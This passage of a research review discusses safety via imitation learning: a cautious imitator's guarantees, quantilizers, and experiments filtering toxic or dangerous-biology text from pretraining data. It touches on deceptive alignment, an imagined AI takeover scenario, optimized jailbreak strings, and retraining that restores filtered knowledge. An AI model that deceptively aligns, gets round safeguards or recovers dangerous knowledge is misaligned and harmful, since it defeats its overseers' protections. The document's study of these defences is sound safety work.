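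Cohen and Hutter admit that the second objection is "not a knockdown argument". The objection depends on the network's design, and parameters shared by the planner and the imitating part complicate it. They also point out that the 2019 paper's examples involve learning from rewards, and that the paper claims only that deceptive alignment could happen. The paper's scope is disputed, since Hubinger has told them he thinks its reasoning applies to every kind of machine learning, including imitation.

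### An imitator that asks for help

All of these replies assume that an advanced imitator will imitate well. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) instead proves a result about a specific algorithm. Its imitator acts in a world that never resets, so one early mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrator, the person it copies, would never have faced. At any step, the imitator can ask the demonstrator to act in its place.

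The imitator starts with a list of models of how the demonstrator might behave, and gives each a prior weight. It then works as follows:

1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights with Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns.
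4. It acts with these probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose the choice is whether to pay an invoice or wait, and α is 0.01.

| Model | Weight | Probability of paying | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.045 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D (dropped) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
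| Lowest among A, B and C | | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The imitator pays with probability 0.60, waits with probability 0.10, and asks for help with probability 0.30. If the true demonstrator is one of the kept models, the imitator is never more likely to take an action unassisted than the demonstrator is to take it. The imitator asks for help less often as the models come to agree.

Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had 531,441 models to choose from. Of the 32,768 steps in each run, about 12,300 called for a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

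### How weak the guarantee is

The proof assumes that one of the models on the list describes the true demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic. For a real person, the list would have to include an exact program for that person's behavior. They also assume that the world responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes it.

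Let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator did everything, and let w be the prior weight of the true model. The probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge, and that the true model stays among the kept ones throughout, is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s / 27p)^(1/3))]³

where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

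As p approaches zero, so does this bound, which is why Cohen and colleagues say that the imitator preserves unlikeliness. But it shrinks extremely slowly. Take 2 actions, α = 0.01, w = 0.1, 100 steps and a human probability of one in a billion:

- s is 504 million, so t²s is about 5 trillion.
- The expression in square brackets is about 38.4, and its cube is about 57,000.
- The bound is therefore about 89 million.

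This bound exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the probability. It would fall below 1 only if the human probability were about 10^−7,446 or smaller.

The imitator also has up to a 10% chance (α/w) of dropping the true model at some point, and the bound doesn't cover what happens then. Lowering α to 10^−10 would reduce this chance to at most one in a billion but would make s 10^24 times larger.

A simpler calculation gives a tighter limit over short periods. While the true model is among those kept, an action can happen at each step either because the imitator chooses it or because the demonstrator does when asked. Each of these is at most as likely as the action would be with the demonstrator in charge, so the probability at most doubles with each step. Over ten steps, a probability of one in a billion can therefore rise to at most about one in a million. After 30 steps, this limit also exceeds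 1.

The algorithm probably works much better than the proof guarantees. Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rarer over time. They cube the probability of a request at each step and prove an upper limit on the expected sum of the cubes. If all the models in the travel agency had equal prior weight, the limit would be roughly 10^50, which is too high to rule out a request at every one of the 32,768 steps. The imitator asked for help at only about 487 steps. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the bounds can be improved. The theorem shows that a cautious imitator can in principle keep rare disasters rare, but it gives no usable safety figure for a real system.

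### Quantilizers

A pure imitator is only about as good at its job as the people it copies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) presents a compromise called a quantilizer, proposed by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Her full paper followed at a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, for example one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to turn out and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the action it rates highest.

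Choosing from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so expected harm also rises by a factor of at most 1/q under any measure of harm. Suppose a stock trader has 1,000 equally likely actions, and one of them causes a crash that costs other people $1 million. In the worst case, that action also looks the most profitable.

| Choice of action | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
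|---|---|---|
| Imitate the trader (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Top 10% (q = 0.1) | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Top 1% (q = 0.01) | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| Always the best-looking action | Certain | $1 million |

If the harmful action doesn't look profitable enough to make the top 10%, the quantilizer never takes it. Sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the best has a similar limit. With 10 samples, any given answer is at most 10 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw.

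The guarantee gets weaker when the system makes many decisions. If a crash requires two harmful trades in a row, and a human would make each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, choosing each trade from the top 10% can make the crash 100 times as likely. If it requires ten such trades, the crash could be 10 billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary human actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

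The result also depends on the human actions the quantilizer starts from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with only one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. It also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. According to *When to use quantilization*, if nobody can put a limit on the hidden harm in the human actions, there is no limit on the quantilizer's harm either, and plain imitation is the only choice with any guarantee.

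In practice, developers would have to use a model's predictions of what a trusted person would do in place of the person. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that keeping an advanced reward-trained agent close to such predictions doesn't reliably control its behavior. They suggest a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Whose rate does a language model copy?

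Both the theorem and the quantilizer start from a demonstrator's actions. A base model has no single demonstrator, because its corpus mixes text by many authors.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 post by Yudkowsky, a reader quotes the pseudonymous writer Janus, who calls such models simulators. The way a model continues a text reflects everyone who might have written that text. Suppose 1 in 1,000 bookkeepers would steal from an employer. An imitator of one honest bookkeeper would never steal, but a perfect imitator of the whole group would steal in about 10 of 10,000 separate jobs. This is the average human rate, but employers try to hire people who are more honest than average. Someone who posts a thousand pages also has as much influence on the corpus as a thousand people who post one page each.

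People also write about crimes much more readily than about ordinary days. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 residents, one person commits a burglary on a certain day. Five news reports describe the burglary, and residents write 45 posts about everything else. Burglary occurs in 1 of 10,000 residents' days but appears in 1 of 10 texts, a thousand times the real rate. Text could underrepresent other crimes, because embezzlers rarely publish their methods and blackmailers' messages usually stay private. No published study found so far compares how often people write about harm with how often they do it, so the audits' estimates of toxic text can't serve as estimates of human misconduct.

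Writers also describe acts they never committed. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen in which an imitator comes to believe it is a character in a story about a superintelligent AI that takes over the world. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitator of them wouldn't produce a plan that works, even if it had an internet connection.

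The reply is much weaker for crimes that authors do understand. A novelist may research how to forge an invoice and describe it accurately without ever forging one, but the corpus contains only the description, not the novelist's conduct. A chatbot that continues the novel produces more fiction, whereas an agent with access to a company's accounts commits fraud if it writes the same invoice and sends it.

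Learning from human text also does not necessarily limit a model to human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting such text is harder than being a human. For example, a chemist can read a result off an instrument and type it, while a model has to work it out from the preceding text. A model could therefore be able to fix a flawed plan in a novel. But as long as it only imitates, it should reproduce the novelist's mistakes, and it would produce the better plan only if a prompt or later training on rewards led it to.

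## What happens when toxic and harmful text is filtered out

Researchers have trained small models with and without toxic text to test whether removing harmful text makes a model that imitates its corpus safer. Base models trained on less toxic text produced less of it. But filtering alone did not make models better at resisting harmful requests, and several methods for suppressing toxic output worked better on models trained on plenty of toxic text.

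The models in these experiments have at most 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 501 billion for Beam, so the results may not carry over to the systems people use. Most experiments measured rude or hateful language, though a few measured how often a model complies with harmful requests, which is a closer proxy for harmful planning.

### How much filtering reduces toxic output

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to see how the choice of data affects them. In one set of experiments, they scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API and removed those that scored above a chosen threshold. They started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with its usual blocklist, and tested the blocklist separately.

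The table shows how each filter changed the results relative to a model trained on all the documents. Recognition was measured by training each model further on examples of toxic and harmless text, then having it classify new examples.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
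| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Blocklisted words | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter removed every document with a score above 0.3 but only halved toxic output. The remaining documents could still contain some toxic sentences. Some of the test prompts were also toxic, so the models had something to imitate besides their training data. On the Pile, the same threshold removed 40% of the text and cut toxic output by 31%.

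Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter the corpus and to grade the output. Any kind of harmful text that the tool doesn't detect would have passed the filter and gone uncounted in the results.

The strictest filter lowered recognition scores unevenly across four test sets. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest set, which contains hate speech designed to fool classifiers, but by less than one point on another. The decline in question answering may have little to do with toxicity, because the models trained on filtered data also had less data to learn from.

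Filtering out low-quality pages improved question answering but unexpectedly raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. This may be partly because highly toxic documents tend to score well for quality. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic output, by about 10%.

Of all the sources in the Pile, books had the most profane and sexual text, but they also scored high for quality. Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile with one source missing at a time. Removing the books, about 7% of the text, was one of the three changes that reduced toxic output most, but it also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%. The experiment did not separate novels from nonfiction.

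### Labeling toxic sentences instead of removing them

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for ways to train on toxic text without teaching a model to produce it. Their models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. The most successful method, conditional training, works like this:

1. A classifier scores every sentence in the corpus for toxicity.
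2. Software puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of nearly every sentence, depending on its score.
3. The model trains on the marked text with the usual cross-entropy loss.
4. To generate text, the operator starts with the "good" marker.

The standard model's unprompted output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditional training lowered the average to 0.0011, about 13 times lower than the standard model's. Filtering had the second-lowest average. To filter the data, Korbak and colleagues dropped the most toxic documents and repeated the rest, so the model saw as many tokens as before.

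Conditional training shows that the share of toxic text in a corpus doesn't set a minimum rate of toxic output when the model is used. Both models learned by imitation from the same toxic sentences. But in the marked corpus, the "good" marker comes only before sentences that the classifier rated as harmless. By Bayes' rule, toxic text is therefore very unlikely after that marker, however much of it the corpus contains.

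The protection weakens when someone searches for prompts that draw out toxic replies. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to do this. The worst prompt found for each model produced replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96 for the standard model and 0.16 for the conditional model. The scores were still rising after ten rounds of searching.

Another method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the tokens in toxic sentences instead of raising it. The resulting model's worst prompt scored only 0.008, but the model became much worse at predicting the last word of a passage, a basic test of comprehension.

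Korbak and colleagues also trained some models on ordinary text for the first 50% or 90% of the tokens and on marked text after that. These models remained more toxic than models trained on marked text from the start.

### Adding toxic text to make it easier to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether more toxic text in pretraining could lead to a less toxic model in the end. Their reasoning starts with how a network stores concepts. It represents many of them as directions in a mathematical space, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

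entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

where each v is a direction with length one. A value of 0 means no overlap, and a value of 1 means that two concepts lie along the same line. If toxicity overlaps with medicine, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity will also disturb what it has learned about medicine.

In a toy network with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data had unusually high entanglement. As Li and colleagues added examples of it, its entanglement fell toward 0.8, the average for the other patterns. They predicted that toxicity would behave the same way in a language model.

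To find out, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so adding toxic text did not reduce the other data. The version without 4chan posts still contained some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues labeled 2.1% of C4's pages toxic.

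They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic:

- A prompt asked for respectful and unbiased text.
- Steering found directions linked to toxicity inside the network and shifted the model's activity away from them as it wrote.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on good responses.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

The table compares the model trained without forum posts to the one trained on 10% forum posts. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of prompts, ToxiGen (about minority groups) and Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). The loss columns show each model's loss on ordinary web text.

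| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
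| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on the forum posts was 20% more toxic on one test and 48% more toxic on the other. The share of toxic text in the corpus must have risen several times over, so toxic output again changed less than in proportion to the data. With every treatment, though, the model trained on the posts was less toxic than the one trained without them. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% forum posts and shrank beyond that.

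Some of this advantage comes with worse next-token prediction. Strong steering raised the loss of the 10% model from 2.62 to 3.23, which cuts the typical probability it gives the correct next token from about 7.3% to 4.0%. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the 10% model with medium steering (2.85) and the 0% model with strong steering (2.88). Their RTP scores are nearly equal, at 14.3 and 13.3, but the 10% model still does much better on ToxiGen. The DPO result is more impressive because the 10% model's toxicity on RTP fell to less than half the 0% model's, at almost the same loss.

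Li and colleagues also ran one test with harmful requests, using an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the 0% model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point gap could easily be chance, and the 10% model may have complied less often partly because steering had damaged it more.

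The experiments show that a more toxic base model can lead to a less toxic finished model. But they covered only one model size and one forum, which is too little to support the researchers' claim that they definitively answer whether developers should filter toxic text.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues combined filtering with new text about harm. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, using their 0-to-5 severity scale to decide what to do with each web page:

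1. They kept pages with a score of 0 as they were.
2. For pages with scores of 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text with context about the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
3. For pages with scores of 4 or 5, a language model wrote conversations in which an assistant refuses a related request.
4. It also turned these refusals into short moral lessons in the style of educational websites.

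All the models then had the same post-training, including examples of refusals, after which almost none of them complied with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues next trained them on grade-school math problems, which is harmless in itself but can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the math training.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
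|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | About 8% |

Filtering alone raised compliance by five points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. The difference is small and appears to come from comparing one model of each kind, so it is better evidence that filtering failed to help than that it did harm. The larger improvements came from adding text. *Alignment Pretraining* also relies on added documents, which are about AI systems, and does not obviously require filtering the rest of the corpus.

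The warning tags resemble Korbak and colleagues' markers. Software inserted a special tag at random points in unsafe text, about once every 20 tokens. When the finished model writes, a search procedure tracks several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Adding tags only during post-training was much less effective and left compliance at about 30%.

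Maini and colleagues' results show little sign that training only on safe text makes a model lose much factual knowledge, though they warn that it could. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the unfiltered model, 42.7% for the filtered one and 42.9% for the one trained with the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons. The web pages had already been selected for educational value, so the filter may have had little useful text to remove.

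### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same model size and the same rewritten pages, refusals and tags, but varied when this material entered a 600-billion-token pretraining run: at the start, after 20%, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text rated safe.

With ordinary sampling, the base models that got the new material after 20% or 60% of the run were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further training on math problems, introducing the material about 20% of the way through the run worked best. However, when the search procedure used the tags to guide the model's writing, including them from the beginning usually worked best.

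This seems to contradict Korbak and colleagues, who found that starting late was worse. The difference is that their late-starting models had already trained on unmarked toxic text, while Sam and colleagues' models had trained only on safe text. Both results are compatible with the view that a model should not train on harmful text before it has some way to distinguish it from safe text.

The evidence for an ideal starting point is weak. Models that started on the new material earlier also saw more of it, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently give safer models, which suggests that timing matters too. Their error bars seem to reflect repeated sampling from the same models, and another training run might rank the starting points differently.

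Sam and colleagues also had no model trained on unfiltered text, so their results show that safe text alone is worse than safe text plus lessons about harm, but they don't show that it is worse than leaving the harmful pages in. Several of these researchers also worked on Maini and colleagues' study, so the two studies are not independent.

### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from testing models at different stages. Longpre and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all found that, before any attempt to suppress toxicity, a base model that has seen less toxic text writes less of it. Li and colleagues' work is also the main evidence that toxic data can help, but the forum posts became an advantage only once the researchers tried to suppress toxicity.

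Korbak and colleagues concluded that it is better for a model to avoid bad behavior from the start than to learn it and then unlearn it, but Li and colleagues got their best results from models that had first learned it more thoroughly. In both studies, the best model had seen toxic text and could distinguish it from other text. Korbak and colleagues used markers to show the model the difference, while Li and colleagues relied on the model to learn it from more examples.

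Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data can leave the finished model more toxic if developers later use DPO. In Li and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the forum posts raised toxicity on RTP from 13.0 to 29.7 after DPO, but made little difference after supervised fine-tuning. The effect of toxic pretraining data on a finished assistant therefore depends on the post-training method, and none of these studies tested the far more extensive post-training that large commercial models receive.

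Filtering clearly reduced insults and hate speech but had little effect on compliance with harmful requests. Compliance rates were 80% and 82% for Li and colleagues' unsteered models, and 43.8% and 38.8% for Maini and colleagues' models after the math training. Both tests were severe and could have hidden a benefit in ordinary use. One used optimized attacks, and the other followed training that had weakened the models' refusals.

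The difference may arise because a model can pick up insults as a style, directly from examples. It can help with fraud by drawing on general skills and on facts about banks and invoices that appear throughout ordinary text. Removing pages that promote fraud leaves most of those skills and facts in place. Filtering may work better for specialized knowledge that appears in few documents, such as how to make certain weapons.

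### Whose text the filters remove

Filters also remove harmless text, and some groups lose more of it than others, as Dodge and colleagues found for C4's blocklist. Stranisci and colleagues compared this blocklist, which is mostly sexual words, with a list of slurs and two classifiers. They chose these four filters because developers widely use them, citing earlier work by Stranisci and Hardmeier.

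The researchers examined 72,659 sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Of these, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. It also flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. The slur list flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%).

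The sample leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages are not the chance that a filter will remove a given mention of a group. Some of the gaps may reflect real differences in content, for example if pornography and escort advertisements mention women more often than men.

Many of the removals are probably mistakes, since the two annotators would have kept most of the flagged sentences they read. In 76 cases from the full sample of 500, they wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information. One such sentence, which a classifier had flagged as toxic, explained how to examine a wart. In other cases they worried about losing political views, descriptions of a group, or people's accounts of their own experiences.

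Three classifiers that developers use to screen chatbot conversations had a similar bias. Llama Guard, for instance, flagged 38.1% of the sentences about transgender people and 21.5% of those about cisgender people. Filtering can therefore remove text about the same group from both the corpus and a chatbot's answers. Stranisci and colleagues did not train any models, so their audit doesn't show how much removing text from the corpus changes what a model writes.

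Developers may be able to get the benefits of filtering without this drawback. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the blocklist removed 21% of C4 and cut toxic output by 26%. Filtering with Perspective API at a threshold of 0.7 cut toxic output by 24% while removing only 14% of the text. The comparison somewhat favors Perspective API because it also graded the output. The tool also has its own biases and wrongly labels some neutral text as toxic.

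## What happens when dangerous knowledge is filtered out

Filtering works better on specialized knowledge than on toxicity. Models pretrained without text on a dangerous subject are much worse at answering questions about it but keep nearly all their other abilities. Filtering would probably do less to reduce a model's ability to plan a crime, because most of what that requires also appears in ordinary text.

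### Why knowledge differs from a tendency

To cause harm, a model usually has to attempt something harmful and succeed at it:

rate of harm = rate of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Filtering out dangerous knowledge lowers a model's capability to succeed at harmful tasks, whereas developers who filter out toxic text mostly hope to lower its propensity to attempt them. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 100 requests for dangerous instructions, and its instructions work half the time. Then 1 in 200 requests produces working instructions. If a filter cuts the success rate from 50% to 5%, only 1 in 2,000 requests does, even though the model complies as often as before.

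Filtering out dangerous knowledge offers protection even if the model never refuses a request. A blog post introducing one filtering experiment, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb, which would be little help to a bomb-maker. But filtering doesn't prevent harm that takes no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter.

### Models that never learned a subject

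In the paper itself, also called *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to keep the models ignorant of biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their full filter has two stages:

1. Software searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the subject. It flags documents that contain at least two of them.
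2. A classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final phase on higher-quality text. The "weak" filter does the same in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final phase, and removes 4.96% of documents there.

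The table shows the models' accuracy on questions about the filtered subject and on general tests. In the first column, the model sees four possible answers and picks one. In the second, it rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would give 25% in both.

| Model | Filtered subject, four choices shown | Filtered subject, choices hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
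| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer choices are hidden, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. They score better when the choices are shown, but this may partly reflect test-taking tricks. In the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models answered 32% of the questions correctly without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, but some clues to the answers probably remain.

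The strong filter removes a lot of harmless text. On a test set, the word list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much more lenient filter, which removed a document only if the classifier scored it at least 0.5. That filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, so only about one in nine of the documents the strong filter removed was likely to be about the target subject, based on the classifier's scores. General ability hardly declined, but the general tests might not detect the loss of a narrow specialty.

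### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a safeguard for such models has to survive retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on papers about the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by existing post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a network's internal processing of text about a subject. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

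Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the amount used in pretraining, and a retraining run took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this isn't much. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training data, since the collection of papers they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Retraining looks much easier in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, its filtered one-billion-parameter model predicted the text of other medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model can probably make much of that improvement by learning how such papers are written, long before it can answer hard questions about medicine. *DETER*'s models were also trained on far less text than O'Brien and colleagues'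 models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Glarou and Jaggi then trained a model to get worse at predicting some of the documents they had filtered out, adding one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many, and its general abilities suffered little. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing information is the only reason O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are slow to retrain, because rearranging a model's parameters can also slow retraining without changing its answers.

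A more basic limit of filtering is that models can still understand and use dangerous information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. An AI agent with a search engine could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine, in which case the model may add little. But it could add more if the person couldn't understand the results.

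### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's weapons-knowledge filters on pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, filtering the data for only one model in each pair. Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%.

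That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues call it a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would give. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

(8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Measuring from chance makes sense because a model that guesses every answer still gets a quarter of them right. If each model had learned some answers and guessed the rest, the scores imply that the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Filtering therefore had little knowledge to remove, and it left two thirds of that in place. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced above-chance accuracy by 42% when the choices were shown and eliminated it when they were hidden.

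Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code, but the results for mathematics were noisy. They don't give the size of the models or say how much text the filter removed.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test results can be a poor guide to how well it filters. Their most accurate classifier was a large model following written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier trained for the task. Filtering with both did not reduce dangerous knowledge, although the smaller classifier worked well alone. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which they had tested the classifiers.

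### Filtering single tokens

A page about farming may contain one paragraph about treating food poisoning. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the paragraph or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, as Glarou and Jaggi later did, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

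They trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. The context matters because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. They then tried two ways of filtering:

- In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but gets no training on how to predict them.
- In removal, software also replaces each medical token with a "hidden" marker, so the model never sees it.

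For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams.

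Filtering doesn't get safer in every respect as models get larger. Larger models needed less retraining, relative to their pretraining, to recover the filtered knowledge, although filtering resisted retraining better than a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. They point to GPT-2, which learned some basic French from snippets in its mostly English training text.

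Rathi and Radford's results on refusals differ from those for toxicity. After a little training on refusals, the model trained with removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They suggest that such a model only has to detect unfamiliar words. A toxic message mostly uses familiar words, so recognizing it requires more knowledge of toxicity. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

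### Facts and behavior

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason why filtering seems to work for biology but not for toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model can't easily learn it elsewhere once those documents are removed. Being rude or agreeing to help with a crime takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from a few examples or from ordinary text. The researchers therefore expect filtering to work for knowledge, but think models may need to see bad behavior to learn to avoid it.

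They found some support for this when they retrained Maini and colleagues' models, since the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. But none of these experiments compares the two directly. The biology experiment filtered out nearly everything on its subject and tested factual knowledge. The experiments on harmful requests used different filters and models, and tested whether a model would comply.

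A model may also be able to infer a filtered fact from hints in many harmless documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between a city with a code name and various known cities. No training example named the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its food. Such inference was unreliable, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to compare them. Filtering probably protects best when a fact is both rare and hard to infer, and more capable models may be able to infer more.

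### Planning a crime without the manuals

Filtering may not remove planning, because planning is mostly a general skill rather than a set of rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis might seem to predict otherwise, since planning is a capability.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offer indirect evidence on where such skills come from. They estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two language models. The answers to factual questions appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The answers to simple mathematics problems almost never did. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematics problem tended to influence answers to others of the same type, apparently because they demonstrated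 the method.

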